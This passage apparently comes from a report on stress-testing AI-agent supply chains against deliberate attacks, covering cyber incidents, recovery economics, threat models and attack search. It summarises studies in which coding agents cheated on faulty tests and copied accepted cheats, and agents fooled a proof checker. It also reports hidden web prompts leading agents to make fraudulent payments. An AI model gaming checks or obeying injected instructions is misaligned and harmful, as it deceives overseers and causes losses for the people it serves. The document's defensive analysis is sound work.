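| Against the Wolfpack attack | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

The random and Wolfpack columns differ partly because the random attack forces agents to act at random, while the Wolfpack attack forces them to take their worst actions. Still, the middle row should concern stress testers, because teams trained on random attacks coped fairly well with those but lost more than a third of their battles to an attacker that targeted the helpers.

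In a supply chain, the helpers are back-up suppliers, spare trucks and the warehouses that lend stock to others. An attacker might close one supplier, watch where the orders go, and send false orders to the supplier that takes over. The Wolfpack attack instead predicts the response in advance, using the values that the team has learned to assign to its actions. Watching the response is easier, because an outsider would rarely have those values.

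All these attacks work by forcing agents to act badly, so the encouraging result in the third row may not extend to attacks on what agents observe. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 82,000 experiments on robot hands, drones, traffic control and power grids. In these experiments, teams that withstood disturbances to every agent's actions could still fail when a single agent's observations were disturbed. A supply chain trained to cope with badly behaved carriers may therefore remain vulnerable to one false stock count.

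### Cheating that spreads through shared records

Agents also learn from one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

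A supply chain equivalent would be a purchasing agent that splits a $15,000 order in two to stay below a $10,000 limit. If the ordering system accepts both halves, other agents that see this may conclude that splitting orders is allowed. An attacker who compromised one agent could then weaken the limit for all of them without sending the others any instructions. This too is an inference, since all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems.

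The cheating also spread when nobody had approved it. Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours but not whether the system had accepted it. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Detecting a bad order may therefore not stop other agents from copying it if they can still read how it worked.

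The effect has limits. All the agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A company therefore can't assume that all of one developer's models are safe.

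Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also find one themselves. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs. One found a way to fool the automatic checker, and others learned the trick from a shared library and private messages. Some agents detected the cheating and raised the alarm. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board in a real incident. The agents that found the board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

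Warnings from honest agents help most if they come before the system accepts the cheating. In teams with one cheater whose work the system had not labelled, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. A note in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. An ordering system that approves purchases within seconds leaves honest agents almost no time to object.

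## Recovery while the attack continues

Stress tests usually give each site a fixed time to recover, such as six weeks. This suits a fire, because reopening the factory doesn't start another one. After an attack, the length of the recovery depends partly on the attacker, who may still be inside the company's computers when repairs begin, may have damaged the backups, and can choose when to strike again.

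### Detection, containment, restoration and trust

To recover from a computer attack, a company has to detect the attacker, stop him from doing further damage, restore its systems, and then find out whether it can trust the data in them. Recovery from a fire is mainly restoration, because people notice a fire quickly, firefighters usually put it out within hours, and it does not change the stock records.

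Slow detection makes restoration harder. Suppose an attacker enters ten weeks before doing any visible damage, and the company keeps its backups for four weeks. Every backup may then contain the attacker's way back in. Even if someone finds a clean copy from before the break-in, it lacks ten weeks of records. At 200 orders a day, staff would have 14,000 orders to re-enter or check, ideally against suppliers' invoices.

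Reopening early is also risky. Suppose that cleaning and restoring the systems takes three weeks, with a 30% chance that the company misses something and the attacker shuts it down again as soon as it reopens. Each repeat takes another three weeks and carries the same risk, so the expected recovery time is

3 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 4.3 weeks

If a company reopens after three weeks with a 30% risk of having to start the recovery again, recovery takes an average of 3 ÷ 0.7 = 4.3 weeks. A fourth week of checks that cuts the risk to 5% gives almost the same average, 4 ÷ 0.95 = 4.2 weeks. But with five weeks of stock, the company has a 30% chance of running out if it reopens after three weeks, and a 5% chance if it keeps checking for a fourth. With three and a half weeks of stock the choice is harder, because the extra week of checks guarantees a shortage of at least half a week. A stress test with a fixed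 three-week recovery would show no shortage with either amount of stock.

### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

The attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) began well before anyone saw its effects. *Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack that caused $2.5 bn hit* (Goldman, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) relies on unnamed people familiar with the investigation. In June 2025, a hacker's online post suggested that someone was inside JLR's network, and the company updated its software and rebuilt an ageing server that its factories used. A separate group of Russian hackers had already got in through weaknesses in the old technology. They waited until 31 August, just before new models went to dealers, to release ransomware (software that locks a victim's files) designed to lock the main servers and the backups. Investigators have not established whether the Russian government directed the hackers.

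JLR shut down all its global systems within hours, which stopped factories in five countries. JLR (2025) reported that production restarted in phases from 8 October and was back to normal by mid-November. That is 38 days to the first restart and about 11 weeks to normal output. Sales took longer to recover. In February, JLR (2026) attributed part of the poor final quarter of 2025 to the time needed to distribute cars worldwide once the factories were running.

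Some of the delay was deliberate. Ashish Shrestha, JLR's security chief at the time, said his team took its time in order to prevent a follow-on attack (Muncaster, 2026, *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*). He also denied widespread reports that the hackers had got in by impersonating staff.

JLR put paying suppliers and distributing parts ahead of restarting its assembly lines. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) of 25 September reports that the company had expanded its invoicing capacity to clear a backlog of payments to suppliers, and that its parts warehouse was returning to full operation. JLR also introduced a £500 million scheme that let qualifying suppliers receive cash when it scheduled production. A simulation that tracks only parts and cars would give invoicing no priority, even though a supplier that runs out of cash may have closed by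 the time the factory reopens.

The non-profit Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost Britain £1.9 billion and harmed more than 5,000 other organisations (Computer Weekly, *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*). JLR bears over half of that cost, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* (2025). The company's annual profit before tax and exceptional items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million, but this is a poor measure of the attack's cost because JLR (2026) also blames American tariffs, the Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models.

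### Shutting down healthy systems

Many of the systems that JLR switched off were probably still working. The NotPetya attack of June 2017 shows why a company might switch off working systems. Russian military intelligence released NotPetya to cripple Ukrainian organisations, and it spread to companies around the world. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) explains that Microsoft had already issued a fix for the flaw that the malware used. But NotPetya could infect one computer without the fix, collect the passwords stored in its memory, and use them to enter computers that had the fix. An up-to-date computer was therefore still at risk while it stayed on the network.

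Suppose an attacker controls the computers at one of a company's ten warehouses, and each warehouse loses $100,000 for every day it is closed. Closing the other nine for three days while staff check them costs $2.7 million. If the company leaves them open and the attacker spreads, all nine close for three weeks, at a cost of $18.9 million. If closing them reliably stops the attacker, it is the cheaper choice whenever the chance of his spreading exceeds

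2.7 ÷ 18.9 = 14%

A burst pipe at one warehouse would give the company no reason to close the others. An attacker could also cost the company $2.7 million just by faking a break-in at one warehouse.

A company that keeps its systems separate has fewer to shut down in an attack. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million to NotPetya, partly because it had never fully integrated its systems. The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million to the same attack in 2017. When intruders took data from one of Maersk's older local systems in 2026, its *IT security incident* (2026) reported no sign of impact on its other systems and no expected disruption for customers. Autonomy may weaken this protection. A purchasing agent that can see and change the stock records of all ten warehouses is more useful than ten separate agents, but it gives an intruder a path between the warehouses.

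### How NotPetya's losses spread to customers

NotPetya entered through Ukrainian tax software and reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies that it hit directly, including Maersk, FedEx and the drugmaker Merck. The eight lost a combined $1.8 billion. The researchers then traced 233 of the companies' customers and 320 of their suppliers.

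To estimate the indirect damage, they compared these firms with similar ones that had no link to the eight. One American maker of medical equipment might ship with Maersk, for example, and another of the same size with Evergreen. If their profits followed the same trend before the attack, the difference that opened up afterwards is a reasonable estimate of its effect:

effect = change in the linked firm's profit − change in the similar firm's profit

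Using a difference-in-differences method and data from 2014 to 2018, the study found that operating profit as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points among customers of the companies that NotPetya infected. That is about a quarter of the median firm's profit. In total, customers lost about $7.3 billion, four times as much as the infected companies. The estimated fall in profit is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.6 points, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.5 points.

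The losses fell on customers with few alternative suppliers. Customers with at least five suppliers in the infected company's industry had no drop in profit. The study found no significant effect on the infected companies' suppliers or on the customers' own customers. Affected customers spent their cash reserves and drew on bank credit, which let them maintain investment and employment, so a company's time to survive can depend on cash as well as stock. Afterwards they were also more likely to find new suppliers and drop the infected ones, so an infected company could restore every server and still not recover all its business.

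The study's design depends on Russia having aimed NotPetya at Ukraine. Foreign companies were hit largely because they had Ukrainian subsidiaries, so for their customers the attack was close to a random disruption. This makes the estimate more credible, but it also means that an attacker who chose a supplier because its customers had no alternatives could probably do more indirect damage per dollar of direct loss.

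### Attacks on factories and logistics in 2026

Attacks on American companies have shifted from stealing data to stopping production, according to a Reuters tally, and often involve impersonation and contractors' accounts (Stanciuc, *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production*, 2026). In July, Coca-Cola's dairy company Fairlife found ransomware, took some operations offline and suspended all its American production, while its Canadian plants kept running (Associated Press, *Fairlife pauses US production after cyberattack breached milk brand’s systems*, 2026). Coca-Cola did not yet know the full scope of the attack (Help Net Security, *Ransomware attack halts Coca-Cola’s Fairlife US milk production*, 2026), so Fairlife had to contain it without fully understanding it.

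On 29 July, an attack on CEVA Logistics disrupted eight European warehouses. TechRadar's *The CEVA Logistics data breach is having major knock-on effects across Europe* (2026) reports that how the attackers got in was unknown, and that the Dutch online shop Bol had to stop selling the goods it kept at one of the warehouses. CEVA said it had contained the attack at the eight sites, but ten organisations reported related data breaches, according to MundoMarítimo's *Ciberataques a CEVA Logistics y Uber Freight elevan alerta sobre vulnerabilidad*.

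Attacks varied widely in how long they lasted. North Carolina's ports detected one on 4 August, followed their contingency plan, and opened their gates at eight the next morning with a warning of delays, according to The Maritime Executive's *Cyberattack Slows Operations at North Carolina’s Three Ports*. Later that month, the medical device maker Boston Scientific had sent staff at Irish plants home and was restoring its ordering and shipping systems in phases, with no completion date, according to DysruptionHub's *Boston Scientific cyber incident disrupts global operations* (2026). Greig (2026) reports in *Shipping giant Maersk says recent cyber incident affected legacy system* that in November, Brazil's largest port, Santos, was still struggling to restore its systems about a week after a ransomware attack.

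Most of these attacks hit ordinary business systems. They are good evidence of how long recovery takes and who else loses money, because an autonomous supply chain depends on the same kinds of servers, ports and warehouses. But they provide almost no evidence of how purchasing or routing agents would behave during a recovery. Agents might rebuild a month of delivery schedules in minutes, or they might place orders based on records that nobody has checked.

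The closest case to an attack on automatic decisions is the attack on refrigeration in French supermarkets on 11 and 12 October. Mathur (2026) reports in *From supermarkets to airports* that it affected about 150 Intermarché and 80 Coopérative U stores. Some refrigeration systems reached 50°C, which spoiled food and started fires, and Intermarché's chief executive estimated that the industry lost tens of millions of euros in one day. A security company had found flaws in one model of refrigeration controller in August, but investigators have not established whether the attackers used those flaws. Such controllers adjust temperatures without anyone's approval, as an agent might adjust orders, but they follow far simpler rules.

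### Working by hand

When United Natural Foods (UNFI), the main distributor to Whole Foods, discovered an intruder in its network on 5 June 2025, it shut down the entire network and processed orders by hand. Some shops had empty shelves. CyberScoop's *United Natural Foods loses up to $400M in sales after cyberattack* (2025) reports that electronic ordering returned on 16 June and the core systems by 26 June. It links the attack to the criminal group Scattered Spider but does not explain how the intruder got in. UNFI's *United Natural Foods, Inc. Provides Business Update* (2025) estimates that the company lost $350–400 million in sales and $50–60 million in net income, before insurance payments that the company expected to be adequate.

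The company normally sells about $87 million of goods a day, or $1.8 billion in three weeks, so it lost roughly a fifth of three weeks' sales. Manual work accounts for only part of the sales it kept, because electronic ordering returned about halfway through. The extra labour, spoilage and inefficiency of working by hand cost about $20 million, much less than the lost sales, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025).

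Similarly, after the 2017 attack on Maersk, the company took ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Its volume fell by only 20% during that time because staff handled the rest manually. FedEx's European subsidiary TNT was still using manual processes six weeks after the attack.

It is less certain whether companies will keep this ability. Alzuhair (2026), in *replacing humans with machines is leaving truckloads of food stranded and unusable*, argues that food companies are abandoning manual procedures as too expensive and no longer train staff to override their systems, so the skill may be missing when a system fails. The argument is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece without measurements. Alzuhair writes that people have to step in after about 72 hours, "based on previous incidents", but gives no data for that figure. One of the article's examples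 only partly supports the argument, because some Australian farmers managed to override the systems during the 2021 attack on the meat company JBS. Futurism goes further and blames AI for the growing number of failures at grocery companies, whereas Alzuhair also credits AI with reducing losses and improving harvests.

Maersk in 2017 and United Natural Foods in 2025 showed that large companies could still work by hand, but they are weak evidence that a company could do so after its agents have placed nearly all its orders for five years. Such a company can run a drill to find out. Suppose it places 200 orders a day and each takes 15 minutes by hand. A trained employee working seven hours can place 28, so the company needs eight people. If only three still know how, they can place 84 orders a day, or 42% of them, and the backlog grows by 116 a day.

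People working by hand can also be easier to deceive. MundoMarítimo reports that Helix, a group that claimed in 2026 to have stolen data from Uber Freight, phones companies' IT help desks to persuade employees to reset passwords. Staff who take orders by phone during an outage need a way to check who is calling, such as calling back on a number the company recorded before the attack.

### Responding before the cause is known

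In November 2026, outages struck Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency within about a week. The government and the companies reported no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in an earlier network fix, JPMorgan a software bug and Apple an internal update. In TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026), the security specialist Findlay Whitelaw warns that timing alone does not establish a common cause or a coordinated attack.

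Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) notes that the published explanations for the outages differ. Its author, who works with technology executives, suspects that pressure to fix security flaws quickly contributed to some of them. Microsoft's November update addressed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier. Installing a fix without full testing can break a system, but full testing gives attackers more time to use the flaw. A company recovering from an attack has less time to make this choice.

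Uncertainty about the cause of an outage can itself disrupt a supply chain. The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* reports that some Americans responded to the outages by panic-buying food, water and batteries. A purchasing agent would have seen accurate records of rising sales and might have ordered as though the rise would last.

When a warehouse loses its ordering system, staff have to respond before anyone has confirmed the cause. JLR learned who had attacked it only when Microsoft told it some days later, after a different group had publicly claimed responsibility. The first steps of a response plan should therefore suit both an accident and an attack. Staff can keep shipping orders that customers have already confirmed, disconnect one set of backups, and save the system's logs before restarting anything. Restoring the latest backup straight onto the main network is sensible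 after an accident but could let an attacker back in. It is safer to start the restored system on a separate network first, although this delays recovery by a few hours if the cause was an accident.

Speed is harder to give up when goods are already on the road. Suppose that 40 trucks are heading for a port when a routing agent receives a message that the port has closed. If the message is true, each truck that keeps going while someone phones the port loses $1,000 in waiting time. If it is false, each unnecessary diversion costs $3,000. The avoidable costs are:

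| Response | Port is closed | Message is false |
|---|---|---|
| Divert all 40 trucks immediately | $0 | $120,000 |
| Divert none until someone confirms | $40,000 | $0 |
| Divert ten immediately and the rest after confirmation | $30,000 | $30,000 |

Diverting every truck immediately is cheapest on average if the chance that the message is false is below 25%. If only 2% of past messages were false, the expected cost is $2,400, compared with $39,200 for waiting, so after an accident, automatic rerouting is much better than waiting for a phone call. But an attacker who knows how the agent responds can send a false message whenever it suits him, so the 2% rate no longer applies. Diverting ten trucks limits the avoidable cost to $30,000 whether the message is true or false, only a little better than the $40,000 that waiting could cost.

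These figures exclude theft, which could cost far more than a wasted journey if the message also gave the trucks a destination. A company can keep most of the speed by letting the agent divert trucks immediately to sites a person approved in advance and requiring a phone call for any other address.

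## Describing the attacker in a stress-test scenario

How often a company receives false messages like the one about the closed port, and what follows, depends on the sender. A scenario for a random disruption needs only a place, a size, a starting day and a length. A scenario for a deliberate attack also needs a threat model, a written statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, budget and ability to adapt.

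### What a threat model contains

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, the US standards agency, 2025) classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when they happen. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* lists the goals as stopping the system, making it give wrong results and exposing private data. A supply chain test also has to cover timing, concealment and feedback, because stock levels change daily and the company reacts to what it notices.

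| Field | Weakest plausible setting | Strongest plausible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Gain from one order | Cause the largest total loss |
| Knowledge | Public prices and delivery times | Stock records, ordering rules and alarm thresholds |
| Access | Can send messages as a customer | Can change records at several firms |
| Attack budget | One false record or one late delivery | Several sites and agents for several weeks |
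| Timing | Has to strike on a set day | Can wait months for the best day |
| Concealment | The company notices at once | The company notices nothing for weeks |
| Feedback | Sees no results and follows a fixed plan | Sees each response and changes the plan the same day |

A scenario should list the attacker's knowledge and access in separate rows. A supplier may see a buyer's stock level but be unable to change it, while an intruder with a stolen password may be able to change it without knowing which change would cause harm.

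The last row determines whether the test includes an adaptive attacker, one who observes the defence or its responses and changes the attack accordingly. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report, describes attacking agents that found no weakness in a large company's public application. They then searched for related systems, found a control panel, and reported breaking into it after hours of trial and error. A test whose attacker follows a fixed plan would have ended at the first failure and counted it as a successful defence.

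### Thieves, extortionists, states and partners

A thief can succeed with very little access. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (July 2026) reported that attackers hid instructions in web pages and led AI agents to make unauthorised payments. Such a thief needs to stay hidden only until the money or goods are gone. He doesn't care whether the supply chain keeps running, and if one company's agent resists, he can try another's.

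An extortionist has to reveal himself to collect a ransom. He wants a stoppage that is expensive but reversible, since a company has less reason to pay for systems it can never get back. He may also threaten to publish stolen data. Ynetnews' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies* names a German maker of garage doors, an Italian manufacturer and an Argentine drug distributor among one group's victims. The group listed at least one victim on its leak site, which usually means the victim has not paid. Many of the group's commands failed at first, but the hackers refined their instructions until some worked. An executive at the security company that studied the attacks estimated that AI had made them 30% to 50% faster, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*.

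States can attack many organisations at once and need not make money from any of them. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reports Anthropic's account of a campaign against about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers. AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but the attackers got into only a few of their targets. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a suspected Chinese operation in July 2026 that spread further, with 12 waves in four days. The attackers started at one Taiwanese government portal, mapped 21 connected systems, and went on to reach seven energy companies and some of the government's IT suppliers.

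Politically motivated attackers don't always want to do as much damage as they can. In April 2025, pro-Russian hackers opened the valves of a Norwegian dam for four hours. The head of Norway's police security service said that such attacks often aim to show what the attackers can do, according to ERR's *Vene häkkerid võtsid Norras veepaisu seadmed oma kontrolli alla*. The worst-case loss is therefore an upper limit on the damage from such attackers and probably a poor forecast of it.

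A dishonest partner already has a valid account and knows how the buyer behaves, so it doesn't need to break in. It can manipulate only its own prices, deliveries and messages, but it can do so for years. It also wants the buyer to stay in business. The supplier that overcharged for boxes gained $3,600 a week because it kept delivering them, so a test that measures only stockouts would miss this kind of attacker.

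### Turning four accidents into attacks

*The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2026) simulated a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer for 150 days, with customers buying an average of ten units a day. It tested four shocks separately, each starting on day 60. These shocks are easy to convert into deliberate attacks because each has a definite size and length.

The simulated supply chain needs to be fixed before it is used to test attacks. With a fixed ordering rule, it met only 11% to 12% of demand under each shock. It would have met nearly 40% if it had served every customer until the shocks began on day 60 and nobody afterwards, so it must have been failing most customers before then. One version with an AI agent did best when the manufacturer lost most of its stock, meeting 17% of demand, because the loss prompted a large emergency order. Dhar reports no run without a shock, so the results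 can't be used to measure how much damage the shocks did.

The paper's title refers to early versions in which agents were supposed to collaborate but often met less than 5% of demand. The manufacturer's agent ordered for the whole chain, but the program had no step for sending the goods on to the retailer. Because of this programming flaw, the result is only weak evidence about how AI agents collaborate. The corrected version met all demand, but Dhar tested it only against the transport shock. It would be the better starting point for a converted test, once the tester has run it without any shock.

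| Shock on day 60 | The same shock as an attack | What the attacker falsifies |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's production time doubles for 20 days | An intruder slows the supplier's machines for 20 days, starting when the manufacturer has least stock | The supplier's system keeps promising normal delivery dates |
| The manufacturer's inbound shipments take longer for 15 days | An intruder in a carrier's booking system adds the same delay for 15 days, starting when the retailer is already short | The tracking page shows the shipments on time |
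| Demand rises 50% for 20 days | The attacker's accounts buy the same 100 extra units while production is slow | The accounts look like many new customers, so the forecast keeps rising |
| 70% of the manufacturer's stock disappears | A saboteur destroys the same number of units just before a large order is due | The stock record still includes them |

To keep the severity equal, the tester should limit the attacker to the number of units the accident destroys. If the manufacturer holds 200 units on day 60, the accident destroys 70% of them, or 140. An attacker who waited until it held 300 and then destroyed 70% would remove 210, and part of the extra loss would come from the larger attack. In the demand shock, an attacker who can't buy all his 100 units shouldn't count as an unserved customer. The tester should therefore measure service only for the customers who would have bought anyway,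 in both the accidental and deliberate versions.

Day 60 is also not a random day, so the tester should compare the attack with the average of a set of runs in which the shock starts on a random day. If the attacker combines two shocks, those runs should include the same two shocks on random days.

Suppose that slow production halves deliveries from ten units a day to five. Over 20 days, the chain falls 100 units short, and a 50% rise in demand also leaves it 100 short. If it has 100 spare units and replaces them as soon as it has a day without a shock, either shock alone costs no sales. If the two overlap, or one follows directly after the other, the chain loses 100 sales. With both starting days drawn at random, that happens 29% of the time:

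average loss on random days = 0.29 × 100 = 29 sales

loss when the attacker chooses the days = 100 sales

The attacker does about three and a half times as much damage as random disruptions do with the same two shocks. The gap would be narrower if the spare stock took weeks to replace, because shocks further apart would then also combine to cause damage.

False reports can also increase the loss. Suppose both shocks start on the same day, so that the spare stock runs out after ten days, and a back-up supplier can send five units a day starting ten days after the manufacturer asks. If the manufacturer learns of the slowdown immediately, the back-up supplies 50 units in time and the loss falls to 50 sales. If the supplier's system hides the slowdown for ten days, the back-up units arrive after the attack ends and the loss is again 100 sales. The tester should run each attack with both honest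 and false reports to separate the effect of timing from that of deception.

### When only one agent can make choices

Testers can also leave out an attacker by fixing how everyone else behaves. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench*, put a language-model agent in charge of the retailer in a 25-week Beer Game. Customer demand jumps from 100 units a week to 400 in week 2. The wholesaler, distributor and factory each order

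order = demand + (400 − stock) + backlog

Under this formula, a wholesaler with 100 units in stock and no backlog orders 700 units when it receives an order for 400. The formula ignores goods already on the way, so these partners overreact, but they never lie, favour another customer or learn from what the retailer does.

The benchmark measures something difficult. With the model DeepSeek-V3, total cost ranged from 19,400 to 56,100 depending on how the researchers organised the agent. A discussion between several copies of the model had the lowest cost of the nine arrangements with DeepSeek-V3 but the highest with GPT-4.1. Yang and colleagues warn against treating any of these results as evidence that agents are ready to make high-stakes decisions alone.

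A dishonest wholesaler would make the game a different test because it could choose when to delay deliveries. Each week, the retailer pays 0.5 for every unit in stock and 1 for every unit it owes a customer. Holding back 400 units for one week would save a well-stocked retailer up to 200 in storage costs, but would add 400 to the costs of a retailer that already owes customers more than 400 units. A delay in a random week might do no harm on average, but a wholesaler can recognise a bad week from a sudden large order, which suggests that the retailer is running out.

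A tester could keep the formula for all three partners and let the wholesaler hold back 400 units once, in a week of its choice. Any change in the retailer's cost would then come from that one decision. In another version, the wholesaler could report that 400 units are on the way when it has sent only 300. Neither version would show how a false order spreads through a chain of learning agents, because three of the four stages would still follow a formula.

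### What attackers can afford

The most detailed recent evidence on the cost of attacks comes from control panels that criminals left open to anyone on the internet. In *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge describes finding more than 20 such panels for Cairn, a program that divides a problem among AI agents. One Chinese-speaking group had 14 of these panels and more than 1,100 attack projects, apparently intended to gain lasting access to online shops and their payment systems.

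Fagerland told Reuters that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of AI processing and broken into more than 100 companies' sites, or about $50 for each success. A second calculation gives the same figure. The average attempt cost about $5, including failures, according to *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), and about 10% of attempts succeeded:

cost per success = $5 ÷ 0.10 = $50

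The agreement between the two calculations is only a limited check, because Fagerland supplied the figures for both. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that the $50 is an estimate, not a confirmed bill. The estimate also leaves out servers, the operator's time and the work of turning access into money.

The attackers often got little for their $50. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the attackers had reached a separate site with only product support information, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating a vendor-run site. Reuters could not establish how much data the attackers took, if any. The $50 average also applies to an attacker who will accept any of 1,200 sites. An attacker who needs to reach one particular company's purchasing agent might spend far more or never get in.

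Other evidence suggests that gaining access takes few resources. In August 2025, a hacker was asking at least $500 for administrator access to a Swedish online shop, according to DNV's *Nordic Watch Threat Insights* (2025), though this doesn't show that anyone paid. The Star's *Hackers used AI to breach 600 firewalls in weeks, Amazon says* (2026) reports that a small group, possibly one person, got through more than 600 firewalls in five weeks by exploiting weaknesses such as simple passwords. All these attackers looked for easy targets. Fagerland saw no obvious state activity, but he assumes that states know how to secure their control panels, so his sample is weak evidence about them.

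A tester can't use cost to justify limiting the attacker to one compromised system, even if the $50 figure is much too low. If a useful system cost 20 times as much, an attacker with $5,000 could still afford five, and Dhar's entire supply chain has three firms. Better limits are the number of systems the attacker can reach from outside, the number of records he can change before someone notices, and the time he needs. Successful break-ins took about 23 hours each, but one operator can run many at once. Cheap AI doesn't make arson or a blockade cheaper, so physical damage needs a separate budget.

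Past attacks can help set the size of each shock. DNV reports that a cyberattack stopped one of the dairy company Arla's German plants for nearly two weeks. The shock in Dhar's test, twenty days at half speed, removes ten days' production, slightly less than the Arla stoppage did. Such cases give only a minimum for what an attacker can do, since nobody knows whether these attackers did as much damage as they could.

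### Reporting a range of attackers

A tester who describes one attacker in detail may prepare the company for only that kind of attacker. A company that expects an extortionist might keep enough cash for a ransom but have no plan for a saboteur who deletes its records. The tester still needs to set some limits on the attacker, because an attacker with none always wins.

To avoid both problems, the tester can repeat the test with several budgets and levels of knowledge and report the losses as a curve. The table gives these losses for the chain with 100 spare units. Every run includes one accidental 20-day surge in demand that starts on a random day. The attacker can add up to three 20-day shocks, each of which leaves the chain another 100 units short.

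| Shocks added | Average lost sales if the attacker picks days at random | If he coordinates his own shocks | If he also sees the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 29 | 31 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 147 | 200 |
| 3 | 148 | 262 | 300 |

An attacker who can't see the surge does best by running his shocks one after another in the middle of the 150 days, where the surge is most likely to meet them. One who can see it only has to wait for it to begin. (In a more complicated supply chain, finding the best days would require a search.)

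Seeing the surge raises the average number of sales lost to a single shock from 31 to 100, so a company facing a small attacker has good reason to keep its daily sales figures private. Against three shocks, secrecy saves only 38 sales out of 300, and extra stock is more useful. Doubling the spare stock to 200 units would reduce the sales lost to the best-informed attacker by 100 in each of the last three rows. The company would then lose nothing to one well-timed shock but would still lose 100 sales to two.

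## Searching for attacks and scoring the results

In a chain with one product and three added shocks, a tester can work out the attacker's best days with little more than arithmetic. Larger networks have too many possible attacks for that, and trying a random sample of them is a poor substitute. Among 20 sites there are 190 pairs. If losing one particular pair costs $100 million and losing any other costs $5 million, the average loss is

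(100 + 189 × 5) ÷ 190 = $5.5 million

and the chance that 100 random draws all miss the expensive pair is

(189/190)¹⁰⁰ = 59%

Even if the tester never draws the same pair twice, the chance of missing the target pair is 47%. Running all 190 pairs would take less than twice as long and would be certain to include it.

Testing every combination of sites soon becomes impractical as attacks grow larger. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five sites out of 200, and at one second per simulation, one computer would need 80 years to try them all. Testing a random sample is faster but can miss many costly attacks. If 1,000 randomly chosen combinations each cost less than $10 million, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of all combinations cost more. That could still be 7.6 million combinations, and an attacker would need to find only one of them.

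### Exhaustive and guided search

An exhaustive search tries every attack on a list. It is certain to find the worst one on the list, provided that each attack gives the same result every time, but it misses any attack that nobody thought to include. It also needs a short list and a fast simulation. If each site in a pair can close in any of 52 weeks, the 190 pairs become

190 × 52 × 52 = 513,760 attacks

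Language-model agents behave differently from run to run, so the tester might have to repeat each attack 30 times, for a total of 15.4 million runs. Grouping similar sites reduces that total. If 12 of the 20 sites are interchangeable shops, only 37 different kinds of site pair remain.

A guided search uses earlier results to decide what to try next. The simplest version starts with any attack, changes one part of it, and keeps the change if the loss rises. This works only if a nearly successful attack scores better than one that is far from succeeding. In the 20-site example, the loss stays at $5 million until the attack includes both important sites, so the search can't detect that it has found one of them. The tester can fix this by also recording how low stocks fell. If closing one site cuts a factory's stock from 30 days to two without reducing sales, the search should keep that site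 in the attack and try closing others with it.

### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers developed adaptive stress testing for aircraft and cars, where failures are too rare to find by random simulation. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop that a supply chain tester could copy:

1. A search program chooses the next disturbance, such as a late truck or a jump in demand.
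2. The simulator applies it, and the system under test responds.
3. The simulator reports how likely the disturbance was and whether the system has failed.
4. The search program uses these reports to choose better disturbances in later runs.

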